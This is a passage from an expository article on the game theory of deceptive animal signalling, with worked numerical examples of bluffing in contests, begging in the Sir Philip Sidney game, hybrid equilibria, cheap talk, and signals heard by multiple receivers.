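The formula also shows what makes bluffing more common. A more valuable prize raises the lying rate. So does a higher C, because an honest weak animal has to fight other honest weak animals and a bluffer does not. With C at 5 instead of 4, the lying rate rises from 20% to about 27%. More weak animals also mean more bluffing, since a bluffer is then less likely to run into a strong rival. The loss to a strong rival's attack has the strongest influence in this example:

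| Loss when a strong rival attacks (F) | Lying rate | False share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 20% | 17% |
| 5 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 80% | 44% |

F varies between contests with factors such as how far apart the rivals stand and how far each can reach. A rival within striking distance can injure a bluffer before the bluffer turns around. At a greater distance, the bluffer may have time to leave, so bluffs should be more common and rivals should pay less attention to threats.

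### Whether anyone could do better

The calculation so far compares only honest weak animals with bluffers. For the mixture to last, no animal, weak or strong, can do better by switching to another strategy. Whether one could depends on the costs of the other fights. Suppose a fight between two strong animals costs each of them 6, and a fight between a strong and a weak animal costs the winner 2 and the loser 14. Attacking a rival that is already fleeing costs 1, as does waiting while a rival attacks. These numbers are also illustrative, but they fit Számadó's assumptions that a weak animal suffers more from fighting a strong rival than a weak one, and that the costs of waiting and chasing are small.

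At a lying rate of 20%, the main alternatives give these average payoffs:

| Animal | Plan | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Shows A, attacks rivals showing A, waits for rivals showing B to leave | 5.9 |
| Strong | Shows A, but waits for every rival to leave | 5.5 |
| Strong | Shows B, then fights everybody | 5.0 |
| Weak | Honest | 0.8 |
| Weak | Bluffs, and leaves if the rival shows A | 0.8 |
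| Weak | Bluffs, and attacks even if the rival shows A | −1.1 |
| Weak | Shows B, but fights rivals showing A | −6.0 |

A strong animal that waited would avoid chasing bluffers, but five sixths of the rivals that show A are strong and attack immediately. Compared with leaving, a weak animal that shows B and then stands up to a rival showing A gains 2 if the rival is bluffing and loses 14 if the rival is strong. It should therefore leave whenever the probability that the signal is true exceeds 2/(14 + 2), or one eighth. Only one sixth of A signals are false, far below the seven eighths above which standing its ground would be better. Attacks by strong animals, rather than resistance from weak ones, therefore limit the bluffing.

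The strategy that comes closest to upsetting the mixture is to bluff and not back down. A weak animal that does this takes the prize from other bluffers, who leave when they see A, but risks full injury in fights with strong rivals. It does badly in the example because bluffers are few and because it loses 14 when a strong animal defeats it, compared with 8 if it leaves under attack. As weak animals become more common, it meets more bluffers and fewer strong rivals. With these payoffs, the mixture lasts only while weak animals make up between about 44% and 57% of the population. Below that range no weak animal gains by bluffing, and above it bluffers who stand their ground do better than those who leave. At 55%, the lying rate is about 35%, and roughly 30% of A signals are false.

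In the example, strong animals get a much higher payoff than weak ones, 5.9 against 0.8. If animals inherited strength and it had no drawback, weak animals would die out and bluffing would disappear with them. The example therefore needs something that keeps producing weak animals, such as youth, hunger or injury. Enquist and Hurd assumed a fixed half-and-half split, and Számadó's first model allowed any fixed share. In Számadó's second model the share of strong animals also evolves, so both types can persist only if strength has a drawback. One possible drawback is a very damaging fight whenever two strong animals meet.

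### What happens when two bluffers meet

The simplified game gives nothing to two bluffers who both leave, as if some third animal took the prize. The published versions of the game are more generous, and this one payoff makes a large difference to the lying rate. If b is what each of two fleeing bluffers receives, the lying rate becomes

x = (q(V/2 + C) − (1 − q)F)/(q(V/2 + C − b))

In Hurd's payoffs, each animal gets V/2 (6 in the example) when both rivals flee, as if they had an even chance of coming back for the prize. Bluffers now gain something from meeting each other, so the lying rate rises from 20% to 50%, and one third of threats are false. Hurd remarked that replacing V/2 with zero would leave all the results unchanged. This is true of honest populations, where two rivals never both flee, but not once some weak animals bluff.

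Számadó's payoffs from 2000 give each of the two V/2 − C, or 2 in the example, which makes the lying rate 25% and the false share one fifth. They also set F, the loss to an animal that flees from an attack, equal to the cost to a weak animal of losing to a strong one, so fleeing gives a bluffer no protection. A bluffer that stands its ground loses as much against strong rivals as other bluffers do, and it wins the whole prize against bluffers that flee. Bluffers that stand their ground should therefore replace those that flee.

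This replacement changes only how bluffers respond to a challenge, not the lying rate. Two bluffers who stand their ground fight each other, and each earns V/2 − C, the same payoff that Számadó's table gave two bluffers who fled. With F and the cost of losing to a strong rival both at 8, the lying rate is 25% either way.

Szalai and Számadó published a later version in 2009 that reduces the loss to an animal that flees under attack. Helgesen and colleagues objected in 2013 that both papers had considered too few strategies and had altered the payoffs. Simulations since then have given conflicting results on whether populations evolve towards such mixtures. The algebra shows that a mixture, once present, can resist alternatives when fleeing is dangerous but still safer than fighting, though it cannot show whether populations would evolve towards one.

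### Threats that expose the sender

In Enquist's game all weak animals are equally weak. Eldridge Adams and Michael Mesterton-Gibbons published a model in 1995 in which strength varies continuously, and it predicts a different pattern of bluffing. They had in mind the mantis shrimp *Gonodactylus bredini*, which lives in cavities in coral rubble. A resident often defends its cavity by spreading a pair of claw-like limbs at an intruder. After moulting, a mantis shrimp is soft and cannot fight. Yet it threatens more often than it does between moults, and it often drives away intruders that would easily have beaten it. In *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* (American Scientist, 1998), Mesterton-Gibbons and Adams ask why only some animals threaten, and why intruders take any notice, if animals that cannot fight can profit from threatening.

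In their model, a resident either threatens or does not, and an intruder then attacks or flees. Each knows only its own strength. If they fight, the stronger one wins and both incur a combat cost, which rises steadily from the strongest animals to the weakest. A threat has no cost if the intruder flees, but it leaves the resident more open to injury, so a resident that has threatened incurs an additional threat cost if a stronger intruder attacks. Hurd calls this kind of cost a vulnerability handicap, because it depends on the signal, the signaller's strength and the receiver's reply together.

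Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons found that this game always has an ESS in which the weakest and the strongest residents threaten and those of intermediate strength do not. A threat benefits a resident only if it turns away intruders who would otherwise have attacked. Weak residents gain more from this than strong ones, because a weak resident would have lost both the fight and its cavity, while a strong resident would have won, so the threat only spares it the fight. But threatening is also more dangerous for weak residents, since a strong resident seldom meets a stronger intruder and the strongest never does. Residents of intermediate strength do not threaten because they have less to gain than the weakest and face much more danger than the strongest.

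As a worked example, again with invented numbers, suppose strength is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the cavity is worth 10. The combat cost falls in a straight line from 8 for the weakest animal to 4 for the strongest, and the threat cost is 13. In equilibrium, residents threaten if their strength is below about 0.06 or above about 0.94. Intruders attack a silent resident if their own strength is above 0.565, and a threatening one if it is above 0.749. A threat therefore deters the 18.4% of intruders whose strength is between those two values, and the strongest 25.1% attack regardless.

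| Resident's strength | Average gain from the intruders it turns away | Average threat cost | Net effect of threatening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.4% of (10 + 8) = 3.31 | 25.1% of 13 = 3.26 | +0.05 |
| 0.5 | 18.4% of (10 + 6) = 2.94 | 25.1% of 13 = 3.26 | −0.32 |
| 0.75 | 18.4% of 5 = 0.92 | 25% of 13 = 3.25 | −2.33 |
| 1 | 18.4% of 4 = 0.74 | 0 | +0.74 |

The resident of strength 0.5, like the weakest, would lose to all the intruders it turns away, but losing harms it slightly less, which is enough to make threatening not worth the risk. The resident of strength 0.75 would have beaten all of them, so threatening would only save it some easy fights at great risk. The weakest resident gains only slightly from threatening here, and would gain more if very weak animals suffered more in fights.

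Most intruders in this population do better not to attack a threatening resident, even though half of the threats are bluffs. An intruder of middling strength that attacks is equally likely to meet one of the weakest residents or one of the strongest. It wins a cavity worth 10 half the time, an average of 5, but the fight itself always reduces its payoff. This reduction is less than 5 only for the strongest quarter of intruders, so only they attack. If many more weak residents threatened, attacking would also benefit weaker intruders. More intruders would then attack, and the additional bluffers would no longer benefit from threatening.

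In a 1995 University of Rochester press release, Adams compared the situation to two-handed draw poker. Each player knows the strength of their own hand but not the other's, and the best play is sometimes to raise on a weak hand. The comparison fits the weakest residents well because they would lose most fights, so their main hope of keeping the cavity is to scare the intruder off.

This result seems to conflict with Grafen's argument that better signallers signal more. Strong residents threaten, while middling ones do not because it is too dangerous for them, and Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons describe this as an instance of the handicap principle. But a successful threat is worth more to a weak resident than to a strong one, and for the very weakest this outweighs the danger. Greater danger to weaker signallers therefore does not guarantee honesty if they also have more to gain.

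### Who does the lying

False threats persist in both models, but the models differ on who sends them. In Számadó's mixture, honest weak animals and bluffers are equally strong and do equally well, so a weak animal's strength does not help an observer predict whether it will bluff. In the model of Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons, strength determines which animals bluff. Every resident below the lower cutoff threatens, every resident between the cutoffs stays quiet, and all but those exactly at a cutoff would do worse by switching. The bluffers therefore form a distinct class, much like the favoured males in Johnstone and Grafen's account of dishonesty, but they are distinguished by their weakness.

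The two models also differ in what sets the amount of lying. In Számadó's model, the fraction of weak animals that bluff settles where bluffing and honesty have equal payoffs. In the model with a continuous range of strength, the cutoff between bluffers and quiet residents settles where an animal at the cutoff gains nothing by threatening. If the population came to contain more very weak residents, a larger fraction of weak animals would bluff in Számadó's model. In the continuous model, intruders would meet more false threats and attack more readily, so only the very weakest residents would still benefit from threatening.

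Mantis shrimps seem to fit the second model better, since freshly moulted animals threaten more than others do. This is weak support, because Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons built the model to explain that observation. Better evidence would be a species in which the weakest and strongest animals both threaten and the middling ones hold back, measured by someone who did not already know of the pattern. Evidence for Számadó's model would be animals of the same strength that behave differently and do equally well.

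Hurd objects that in the 1995 model only the resident signals and only the intruder replies, so the result does not carry over to contests in which both animals display and react to each other. His example of such contests is birds with plumage badges, and Enquist's game does represent them. A mantis shrimp defending its cavity against an intruder is closer to the one-sided game. A resident is in the weakest class from its moult until its new shell hardens, so the same animal can bluff during that period and threaten honestly at other times, without ever mixing its strategy at a given strength.

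## Partly honest signals when lying is cheap

A weak animal that threatens a stronger one risks injury, which limits bluffing. Parents don't attack a nestling that begs when it isn't hungry, and Quanta Magazine's *Hunger Game* reports that careful experiments have found begging to be cheap in most bird species. If cost alone kept begging honest, every chick would beg all the time and parents would stop responding. Some game theorists think such systems instead settle into a state where some well-fed chicks beg and parents ignore some begging.

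### The Sir Philip Sidney game

The biologist John Maynard Smith devised the standard model of begging, the Sir Philip Sidney game, as a simplification of Grafen's model. He named it after the Elizabethan poet who, according to legend, gave his water to a dying soldier because the soldier needed it more. Kane and Zollman (2015) describe the game in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*.

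A child is needy with probability p and otherwise healthy. Only the child knows which. It can beg, which lowers its fitness by c, or stay silent, which has no effect on its fitness. The parent has one piece of food, which it can give to the child or keep. Before any reduction from begging, a child that gets the food has a fitness of 1. Without the food, a needy child has a fitness of 1 − a and a healthy one 1 − b, where a is larger than b. A parent that keeps the food has a fitness of 1, and a parent that gives it away has 1 − d.

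Parent and child share genes, so each also benefits from the other's fitness, weighted by their relatedness k. Feeding a child changes the parent's payoff by ka − d if the child is needy and by kb − d if it is healthy. The parent wants to feed only needy children if a > d/k > b. Food is worth a − kd to a needy child and b − kd to a healthy one, because the parent's loss d lowers the child's payoff by kd. When b is greater than kd, a healthy child wants food that its parent would rather keep.

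Suppose that a = 0.8, b = 0.4, d = 0.36 and k = 0.5. These invented numbers give the following stakes:

| | Needy child | Healthy child |
|---|---|---|
| What the food is worth to the child | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| What the parent gains by feeding the child | 0.04 | −0.16 |

Begging is fully honest if needy children gain by it and healthy ones do not, which requires

a − kd ≥ c ≥ b − kd

Here begging has to cost at least 0.22 and at most 0.62.

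Carl Bergstrom and colleagues found in 1997, as Quanta Magazine recounts, that a signal costly enough to keep it honest can leave both parties worse off than if it had never evolved. Suppose that nine children in ten are needy and that begging costs 0.22. Without any signal, a parent would feed every child, because it gains 0.04 for each needy child it feeds and loses 0.16 for each healthy one. With honest begging, a needy child bears a cost of 0.22 for food it would have got anyway, and a healthy child goes without food worth 0.22 to it. The parent saves an average of 0.016 by not feeding healthy children, but loses an average of 0.099 because it bears half the cost of its child's begging.

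### What happens when begging is too cheap

Now suppose begging costs 0.11, half of what honesty requires, and half the children are needy. At first, only needy children beg, and parents feed every child that begs. A healthy child that begs gets food worth 0.22 at a cost of 0.11, so false begging spreads. If every healthy child begged, parents would lose an average of 0.06 by feeding a begging child, so parents that kept their food would do better and become more common. Once fewer than half of parents respond, a healthy child no longer gains by begging, but a needy child still does, because the food is worth more to it. Healthy children then stop begging, begging becomes reliable again, and parents do better by responding to it.

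Kane and Zollman compare this cycle to matching pennies, a game in which two players each show a coin and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The loser would always rather have shown the other side. The only equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time at random, so that neither can exploit the other. The begging game also has an equilibrium in which both players randomize. Needy children always beg, healthy children sometimes do, and parents respond to some of the begging. It is a hybrid equilibrium because begging only partly reveals need.

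The partly honest equilibrium exists under three conditions. Parents must want to feed needy children but not healthy ones, and the penalty for begging must be too small to keep every child honest. A parent that knew nothing about its child must also prefer to keep the food, which means d is greater than k(pa + (1 − p)b). In the example, d is 0.36 and the right-hand side is 0.30. If the right-hand side were larger than d, parents would respond even if every child begged, so every child would beg.

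Complete silence is also an equilibrium, whatever the cost of begging. If children never beg and parents never give, a child that begs wastes its effort and a parent has no signal to respond to. In the example, even needy children lose by begging if fewer than about 18% of parents respond.

### How often children lie and parents respond

In the hybrid equilibrium, healthy children must do equally well by begging or staying silent, and parents must do equally well by responding to begging or ignoring it. Otherwise one side would shift entirely to the better option.

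Take the parents first. They are indifferent when f, the fraction of begging that comes from needy children, equals the belief threshold L/(G + L). Here the gain from feeding a needy child, G, is ka − d, and the loss from feeding a healthy one, L, is d − kb, so

f = (d − kb)/(k(a − b))

In the example this is 0.16/0.20, so 80% of begging is true. At a hybrid equilibrium, signallers lie as often as receivers will tolerate. The stakes here have the same four-to-one ratio as in the evenly split population of green and dull males, so the lying rate is the same, and a quarter of the healthy children beg.

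For the children, let q be the probability that a parent responds to begging. A healthy child that begs gains q(b − kd) on average and pays c, so it is indifferent when

q = c/(b − kd)

In the example this is 0.11/0.22, and parents respond half the time. At that rate a needy child loses 0.11 by begging but gains 0.31 on average, so it always begs.

A parent that never fed its child would do exactly as well here as one that responds to begging. Begging carries information, since it raises the chance that the child is needy from 50% to 80%, but healthy children that beg cancel all the benefit parents could have drawn from it. The signal therefore falls on the borderline of Searcy and Nowicki's test of honesty on average. Responding stays common only because, if fewer parents responded, healthy children would beg less, and parents that respond would then do better than those that never feed.

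### A costlier signal earns more trust

The cost of begging, c, appears in the formula for the response rate but not in the formula for true signals. Raising it therefore has an odd effect:

| Cost of begging | Parents respond | Healthy children that beg | Needy child's average net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9% | 25% | 0.04 |
| 0.11 | 50% | 25% | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 91% | 25% | 0.36 |
| 0.30 | 100% | 0% | 0.32 |

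Suppose the cost rises from 0.11 to 0.20. At first fewer healthy children beg, because a 50% chance of food is no longer worth the cost. But now more than 80% of begging is honest, so more parents respond, which draws healthy children back. In the end, as many children lie as before, but more parents respond. Needy children are better off even though begging costs them more, because parents now seldom refuse them. Lying stays at 25% until the cost passes 0.22, then drops straight to zero.

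The lying rate depends on how much mistakes matter to the parent and how many children are needy. If a rises from 0.8 to 0.9, so that hunger does needy children more harm, the lying rate rises from 25% to 56%, because parents lose more by refusing a needy child and so tolerate more false begging. If instead the parent loses 0.32 rather than 0.36 by feeding a child, the rate rises from 25% to 67%. The rate falls when fewer children are needy, just as females tolerated less lying when fewer males were high types.

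This division is slightly less exact between relatives. A healthy child's need, b, affects its parent as well as itself, so a change in b shifts both rates, as does a change in d. Between unrelated parties, a change in one side's payoffs shifts only the other side's rate. For example, if acceptance became more valuable to poor suitors and nothing else changed, females would accept signalling males less often, but the same fraction of poor suitors would lie.

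### An honest signal that nobody uses

Theorists knew about hybrid equilibria for some time before they took them seriously. *Signalling among Relatives II* (Lachmann and Bergstrom, 1998) set them aside as "degenerate". Wagner writes in *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling* that the refinements theorists use in economics to discard implausible equilibria often exclude hybrid equilibria.

The economists' refinements rest on a serious argument. Suppose that children also have a loud call that lowers the caller's payoff by 0.30. A healthy child could not gain by using it, because the food is worth only 0.22 to that child. A parent that heard the loud call could infer that the caller was needy and feed it. A needy child would net 0.32 by calling loudly, compared with 0.20 from ordinary begging, so needy children would switch and signalling would become fully honest.

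That works if parents draw inferences from signals that no child sends, but animals whose responses evolved may not do so. While no child calls loudly, a parent that would ignore a loud call does as well as one that would respond, so selection does not favour either. A needy child would do better with the loud call than with ordinary begging only if more than 81% of parents happened to respond to it. Kane and Zollman put a cheap and an expensive signal in the same game and found both an honest equilibrium with the expensive signal and a hybrid equilibrium with the cheap one. Their result illustrates an objection to Grafen, who took his honest equilibrium to show that signals must be honest. Számadó and colleagues object that a partly dishonest equilibrium may exist alongside it, and that a population may settle there instead.

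Kane and Zollman also found a second hybrid equilibrium, in which needy children alternate between the expensive and the cheap signal. They dismissed it because it requires two formulas for the response rate to agree exactly, so the costs and benefits would have to match by coincidence.

### Peacocks and graduates

Begging costs needy and healthy children the same, but needy children gain more from food. Biologists call this a differential-benefit game. The plumage game is a differential-cost game, since acceptance is worth the same to every male but the plumage costs low types more. In *Between cheap and costly signals*, Zollman, Bergstrom and Huttegger (2013) showed that hybrid equilibria occur in both kinds of game. They proposed that these equilibria could explain how communication can be partly honest without large signal costs.

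In the plumage game, acceptance is worth 10 to a male, and green plumage costs a high male 3. Signalling stops being fully honest if green plumage costs a low male 8 instead of 12. At the hybrid equilibrium, females accept 80% of green males, so on average a green low male breaks even and a green high male gains 5. If half the males are high types and the females' stakes are as before, a quarter of the low males are green.

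The same reasoning applies when a favoured class of liars is too large, as with the 30 low males who could grow plumage at a loss of 8. In that case, females accept eight in ten green males, and 25 of the 30 favoured males are green.

A hybrid equilibrium needs cheap signals, but it cannot use just any cheap signal. The response rate that makes low types indifferent must still make signalling worthwhile for high types. If V_H and V_L are the gains from a response, and C_H and C_L the costs of the signal, this means

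C_H/V_H < C_L/V_L

Suppose mating is worth 10 to every male and a green coat costs every male 3. Females would have to accept three in ten males in green coats to keep low males indifferent about wearing one, but high males would then be indifferent too. For the signal to be partly honest, it must cost high males a smaller share of what they gain from mating than it costs low males. It must also cost low males something, because the acceptance rate that keeps them indifferent falls to zero as their cost does, and females then no longer respond to the signal.

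Zollman told Quanta Magazine that a long-tailed peacock at this equilibrium is more likely to be high quality than low quality. That is true only if the peahens' belief threshold is above one half.

Wagner found the same kind of equilibrium in the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market. Workers are of low ability, worth 1 to an employer, or of high ability, worth 2. A degree does not make them more productive, but it costs a high-ability worker half as much as a low-ability one. In Wagner's simplified version, an employer can either trust degrees, paying 2 to workers who have one and 1 to workers who don't, or ignore them and pay everyone the average. A degree that costs a low-ability worker between 1 and 2 can separate the two types. If it costs a low-ability worker less than 1, there is a hybrid equilibrium in which employers trust degrees with a probability equal to that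 cost, and the fraction of low-ability workers who get a degree equals the share of high-ability workers in the population.

If half the workers are able, then half of the others also get degrees, so a third of all graduates are of low ability. Raising the cost of a degree from 0.6 to 0.8 increases the proportion of employers who trust it from 60% to 80% but does not change the number of low-ability graduates. Wagner finds it plausible that real education and status symbols look more like this than like perfect communication, because less productive people invest in them too. He does not test this against data.

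The conclusion that cost does not affect lying depends on giving the employer only two policies. In Spence's model, the employer can pay any wage and pays graduates what they are worth on average. Able workers are worth 2 and low-ability workers 1, which is also the wage without a degree. If a degree costs low-ability workers 0.6, they are indifferent to getting one when graduates earn 1.6. Graduates are worth that much on average when 60% of them are able, which in an evenly split population means that two thirds of low-ability workers get a degree. If the degree costs 0.8, the graduate wage must be 1.8, so 80% of graduates must be able and only a quarter of low-ability workers get one. A costlier signal does reduce lying in this version, because the employer pays graduates more only when a larger share of them are able.

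The same should hold for a parent that can divide its food. If each further mouthful does a child less good than the last, a parent unsure of the child's need does better to give a small meal than to gamble on giving all or nothing. The surprising result that the amount of lying doesn't depend on the signal's cost is therefore specific to yes-or-no responses. Kane and Zollman give mating as the clearest example, and note that thresholds can make other continuous quantities behave as if they came in steps. They leave open what a hybrid equilibrium would look like if need, signals and responses all varied continuously.

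### Why cost matters to bluffers

Responses in the threat game are also all or nothing, but a greater risk of injury does reduce bluffing. Bluffers compete for the same honest weak rivals, so each new bluffer lowers the gains of the rest, and fewer can profit when the risk rises.

A healthy child that begs does not compete with other children that beg. Its payoff falls only if parents respond less, which happens once lying reaches the limit they tolerate. How common lying becomes therefore depends on the parents' payoffs, while the children's payoffs determine how far the response rate has to fall. The same pattern appears in other games where both players mix strategies, such as matching pennies, in which each player's odds depend on the other's payoffs.

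| Source of the mixture | Receivers' response | What sets the lying rate | Effect of a costlier lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few low types can lie cheaply | They always respond | The number of such low types | None, until lying stops paying for them |
| Bluffers reduce one another's gains | Weak animals always leave | The gains and losses of the bluffers | Less lying |
| Low types and receivers both mix | They respond some of the time | The gains and losses of the receivers, and how common low types are | The same lying and more responses |

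The first two mixtures can turn into the third. If the favoured class grows, or if bluffing is so advantageous that it reaches the receivers' limit, receivers start to ignore some signals, and their payoffs become the limit on lying.

### Coarse signals without lies

A signal can also be partly informative when nobody mixes and nobody lies. Economists use "cheap talk" for messages that cost nothing and that the sender can choose regardless of what it knows. *Signaling Games* (2007), an encyclopedia article by Joel Sobel, gives the example of a friend's message, which is easy to leave and may say anything. In the begging game with two states of need, free begging gets no response, but with many degrees of need free signals can work, because even a greedy chick and its parent agree that a starving chick should get more than a full one.

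In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed how signals can stay partly honest even when lying carries no penalty. Suppose that a chick's hunger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The parent wants to give an amount of food equal to the hunger, the chick wants 0.1 more than that, and each is worse off the further the amount is from what it wants. The chick doesn't want unlimited food because it is related to its parent, and beyond some point the harm to the parent outweighs the benefit to the chick. Exact reports of hunger cannot last, since a chick with a hunger of 0.5 would claim 0.6. But a system of two calls can last. Chicks below 0.3 call softly, and the parent gives them the average of that group, 0.15. Chicks above 0.3 call loudly and get 0.65. A chick at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two amounts, so it is indifferent. A chick at 0.2 wants 0.3, which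 is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it has no reason to exaggerate.

The number of useful calls depends on how far the chick's and parent's interests diverge. If the chick wants only 0.05 more than the parent, three calls can coexist, with boundaries between them near 0.13 and 0.47. If it wants 0.25 more, no free call carries any information. *Cheap talk and strategic communication*, a tutorial on the model, also shows that as interests diverge, there are fewer calls, the ranges they cover become more unequal, and they convey less.

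Bergstrom and Lachmann brought this idea to biology in 1998, when, as Kane and Zollman recount, they found such equilibria in a version of the Sir Philip Sidney game with more than two states of need. The equilibria are called partial pooling because several types share one signal while other types send another. Lachmann and Bergstrom proved that these groupings are stable only if each group covers an unbroken range of need, so the hungriest and least hungry chicks cannot share a call while those in between use another. The weakest and strongest mantis shrimps can share a threat because the weakest have the most to gain from it, whereas in the begging game the value of food rises steadily with need. Pooling also lowers signal costs. In a fully honest system, each level of need must have a signal costly enough to deter the level below from using it, so even a very rare type can raise the cost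 for others. That extra cost disappears if the rare type shares a signal with a more common one.

The all-or-nothing signals in Broom and Ruxton's *Some Mistakes Go Unpunished* belong here too, since each reveals a range of qualities and no signaller has to mix. Partial pooling differs observably from a hybrid equilibrium in how animals of the same kind behave. Under partial pooling, every chick with a hunger of 0.5 calls loudly, and parents answer every loud call in the same way. Under a hybrid equilibrium, one well-fed chick begs while another in the same condition stays silent, and a parent may feed one begging chick and refuse the next. The loud call also has no lying rate to measure, because it means that the caller's hunger is above 0.3, which is true of every chick that gives it.

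## Signals heard by more than one receiver

A begging chick may attract a predator as well as its parent, and a threat may reach animals that are not part of the contest. Rowell, Ellner and Reeve (2006), in *Why Animals Lie*, argued that multiple receivers can keep a signalling system partly honest. Their model assumes that several listeners with different payoffs hear the same signal, so a signaller may want one of them to believe it and another not to. It also assumes that signallers and listeners keep adjusting their behaviour to its current payoffs, as individuals learn or populations evolve.

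The version that Jonathan Rowell described to The New York Times (2006) has two receivers. The signaller can be honest or dishonest, and each receiver can treat the signal as honest or dishonest.

### The trouble with one audience

Rowell started from the puzzle that the drongo poses, which is that successful lying should favour listeners that ignore the signal. *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks* reaches this result with a model of plants that warn each other through underground fungal threads. A plant in the model can signal that it is under attack when it is not. Its neighbours then waste resources on defence, which benefits the false signaller because they compete with it. Selection favours the false signal at first, then favours neighbours that ignore signals, so the dishonesty does not last. False signalling of this kind has not been observed in plants,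 though nobody has looked for it.

Receivers can do better by believing reports that are often false if rejecting them is of little use. In the one-receiver game of *When Less is More* (2025), a receiver that believes a true report always gets the right answer, but one that rejects a false report has only a one in five chance of guessing the right answer. The receiver should therefore believe reports as long as more than one in six is true.

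A signaller and a single receiver can also settle into a mixture of honest and deceptive signalling if both randomise, as chicks and parents do when begging takes little effort, but the parents then gain nothing on average by responding. In the model by Rowell and colleagues, at least some receivers can benefit from believing a signal that is sometimes false.

### Courtship and ambush

Male frogs of many species call to attract females. Other males, which hold no territory, listen for these calls and try to intercept the females on their way. A calling male usually courts the females that come, but sometimes he attacks instead. These attacks may be a defence against the sneaking males, according to The New York Times's account of the model. A caller that always courted would lose females to the sneaking males. Attacking sometimes can drive them away, although the caller will also attack some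 females.

Some invented payoffs show how this works. Suppose that one female and one sneak hear each call and decide whether to come. Provided that the female comes, a male who courts earns 10 if the sneak stays away and 2 if the sneak comes too. A male who attacks earns 6 in either case, because he drives off the sneak but also loses some of the females. If the female stays away, he earns nothing. The listeners' payoffs are:

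| Listener | Comes, and the male courts | Comes, and the male attacks | Stays away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Sneak, if the female comes | 4 | −16 | 0 |

The mixture arises only when both females and sneaks can hear the call. If only females could hear it, every male would court, since courting earns 10 and attacking earns 6. If only sneaks could hear it, males would have no reason to call.

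If both receivers listen and males always court, every sneak comes, so courting earns 2 and attacking earns 6. Attacking therefore spreads. Once more than 20% of calls are false, meaning that the male attacks, sneaks lose on average by coming. They begin to stay away, courting becomes more profitable, and attacks become rarer. The two sides balance when 20% of calls are false and half the sneaks come. Courting then earns 6 on average, the same as attacking.

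Females still gain by coming. When 20% of calls are false, a female earns 3 on average, and she would do better to stay away only if more than half were false. So all the females believe the call, but only half the sneaks do. The male lies just often enough to make sneaking unprofitable.

These payoffs determine the balance point, but a population may not settle there. Under the simplest rules of adjustment, the share of false calls and the share of sneaks would cycle around it indefinitely. They would settle if sneaks interfered with one another, so that each gained less the more of them there were. Rowell and colleagues found that honesty and deception could coexist stably in their own equations.

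### What sets the lying and the belief

In the example, a mixture with full belief among females needs three things:

- Attacking must earn more than courting when sneaks come.
- Courting must earn more than attacking when sneaks stay away.
- Females must tolerate a larger share of false calls than sneaks do.

The sneaks' payoffs determine how often males lie. The share of false signals settles at the sneak's gain divided by the sum of his gain and his loss, here 4/(4 + 16), or 20%. If a sneak lost 36 from an attack instead of 16, a false share of 10% would be enough to hold sneaks back. The male's payoffs determine how many sneaks come. If a courting male lost 5 to a sneak instead of 8, 80% of sneaks would come rather than half, and males would lie as often as before. As with chicks and parents, each side's payoffs determine the other's behaviour.

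If females are less tolerant of false calls, they believe only some of the calls. Suppose an attack lowers a female's payoff by 25, so she should stay away once more than one call in six is false. When 20% of calls are false, females begin to leave. With fewer females to intercept, sneaks have less to gain, and it takes less lying to deter them. At the new balance, 80% of females come and one call in six is false. Half the sneaks still come, but females now gain nothing on average from responding. Whether belief is complete or partial therefore depends on whether the wanted or unwanted receivers give up first as false calls become more common.

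The frog case is an awkward example of deception. Searcy and Nowicki's definition requires the receiver's response to benefit the signaller, but a male who attacks a female gains nothing from her approach. He would do better if only the sneak approached. Male green frogs are a more ordinary example. Larger males have deeper croaks, and some small males lower theirs, scaring off rivals that would beat them in a fight.

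Rowell sees such bluffs as support for the model, because a challenger that ignores a deep croak risks attacking a frog that really is big. But threat games with a single opponent also explain why a challenger believes a bluffer. Those games even include two types of listener, since a bluffer profits from weak rivals and gets hurt by strong ones. Bluffing alone therefore can't show that a mixed audience is responsible. A better test would change the audience, for example by removing the sneaking males from a pond to see whether the callers stop attacking. Kern Reeve, one of the three modellers, said in 2006 that the model still needed detailed experimental testing.

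### Private calls and sharper listeners

The mixture depends on both audiences hearing the same call and on neither knowing what the male will do next. Changing either condition in the example has a large effect:

| Change | False calls | Females that come | Sneaks that come | Male earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | All | Half | 6 |
| Only females can hear the call | None | All | None | 10 |
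| Females can tell when he will attack | None | All | All | 2 |
| Sneaks can tell when he will attack | All, until females give up | None | None | 0 |

If only females hear the call and they can tell an attacker from a suitor, perhaps by his posture, a male who means to attack attracts none and gains nothing by lying. He does better to court and tolerate the sneaks. The calls become honest, but he is worse off than when he could lie.

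In the last row, sneaks that can spot an attacker visit only males who are courting, so a male earns 2 by courting and 6 by attacking. All the males turn to attacking. The females can't tell the difference, so they stop coming, and the signal that the sneaks were exploiting breaks down.

Some frogs can deceive some receivers more than others. Males of the tree frog *Smilisca sila* call at almost the same moment as a neighbour. Bats and blood-sucking midges, which hunt the frogs by their calls, go for whichever call comes first, so the male that calls just after his neighbour attracts fewer of them. This illusion fools female frogs less than it fools the bats and midges, according to Purdue University (2020). The trick works because bats and midges hear the calls differently from female frogs, so it would probably be harder to fool a sneaking male of the caller's own species this way.

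Rowell also applied the model to people, with a terrorist organisation as the signaller and its sleeper cells and a government as the receivers. The organisation cannot contact the cells directly, so it publishes its messages, and false ones make the government waste resources on attacks that never come. The false messages work only while some of the public ones are real. If the organisation could contact the cells privately, it would send the real instructions that way, and the government would have little reason to respond to public messages.

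### Bystanders who act later

Bystanders can also observe an exchange between two other animals and later use what they learn. Akcay, Reed and colleagues (2010), in *Indirect reciprocity*, found that song sparrows distrust neighbours they have overheard being aggressive towards others.

The biologist Rufus Johnstone modelled how such eavesdropping affects fights, and Scientific American's *Eavesdropping Increases Violence Among Animals* described his result. He began with Maynard Smith's Hawk–Dove game, in which hawks fight and doves give way to them. When two hawks or two doves meet, each has an equal chance of winning. Johnstone added eavesdroppers, which fight an opponent that lost its last contest and give way to one that won.

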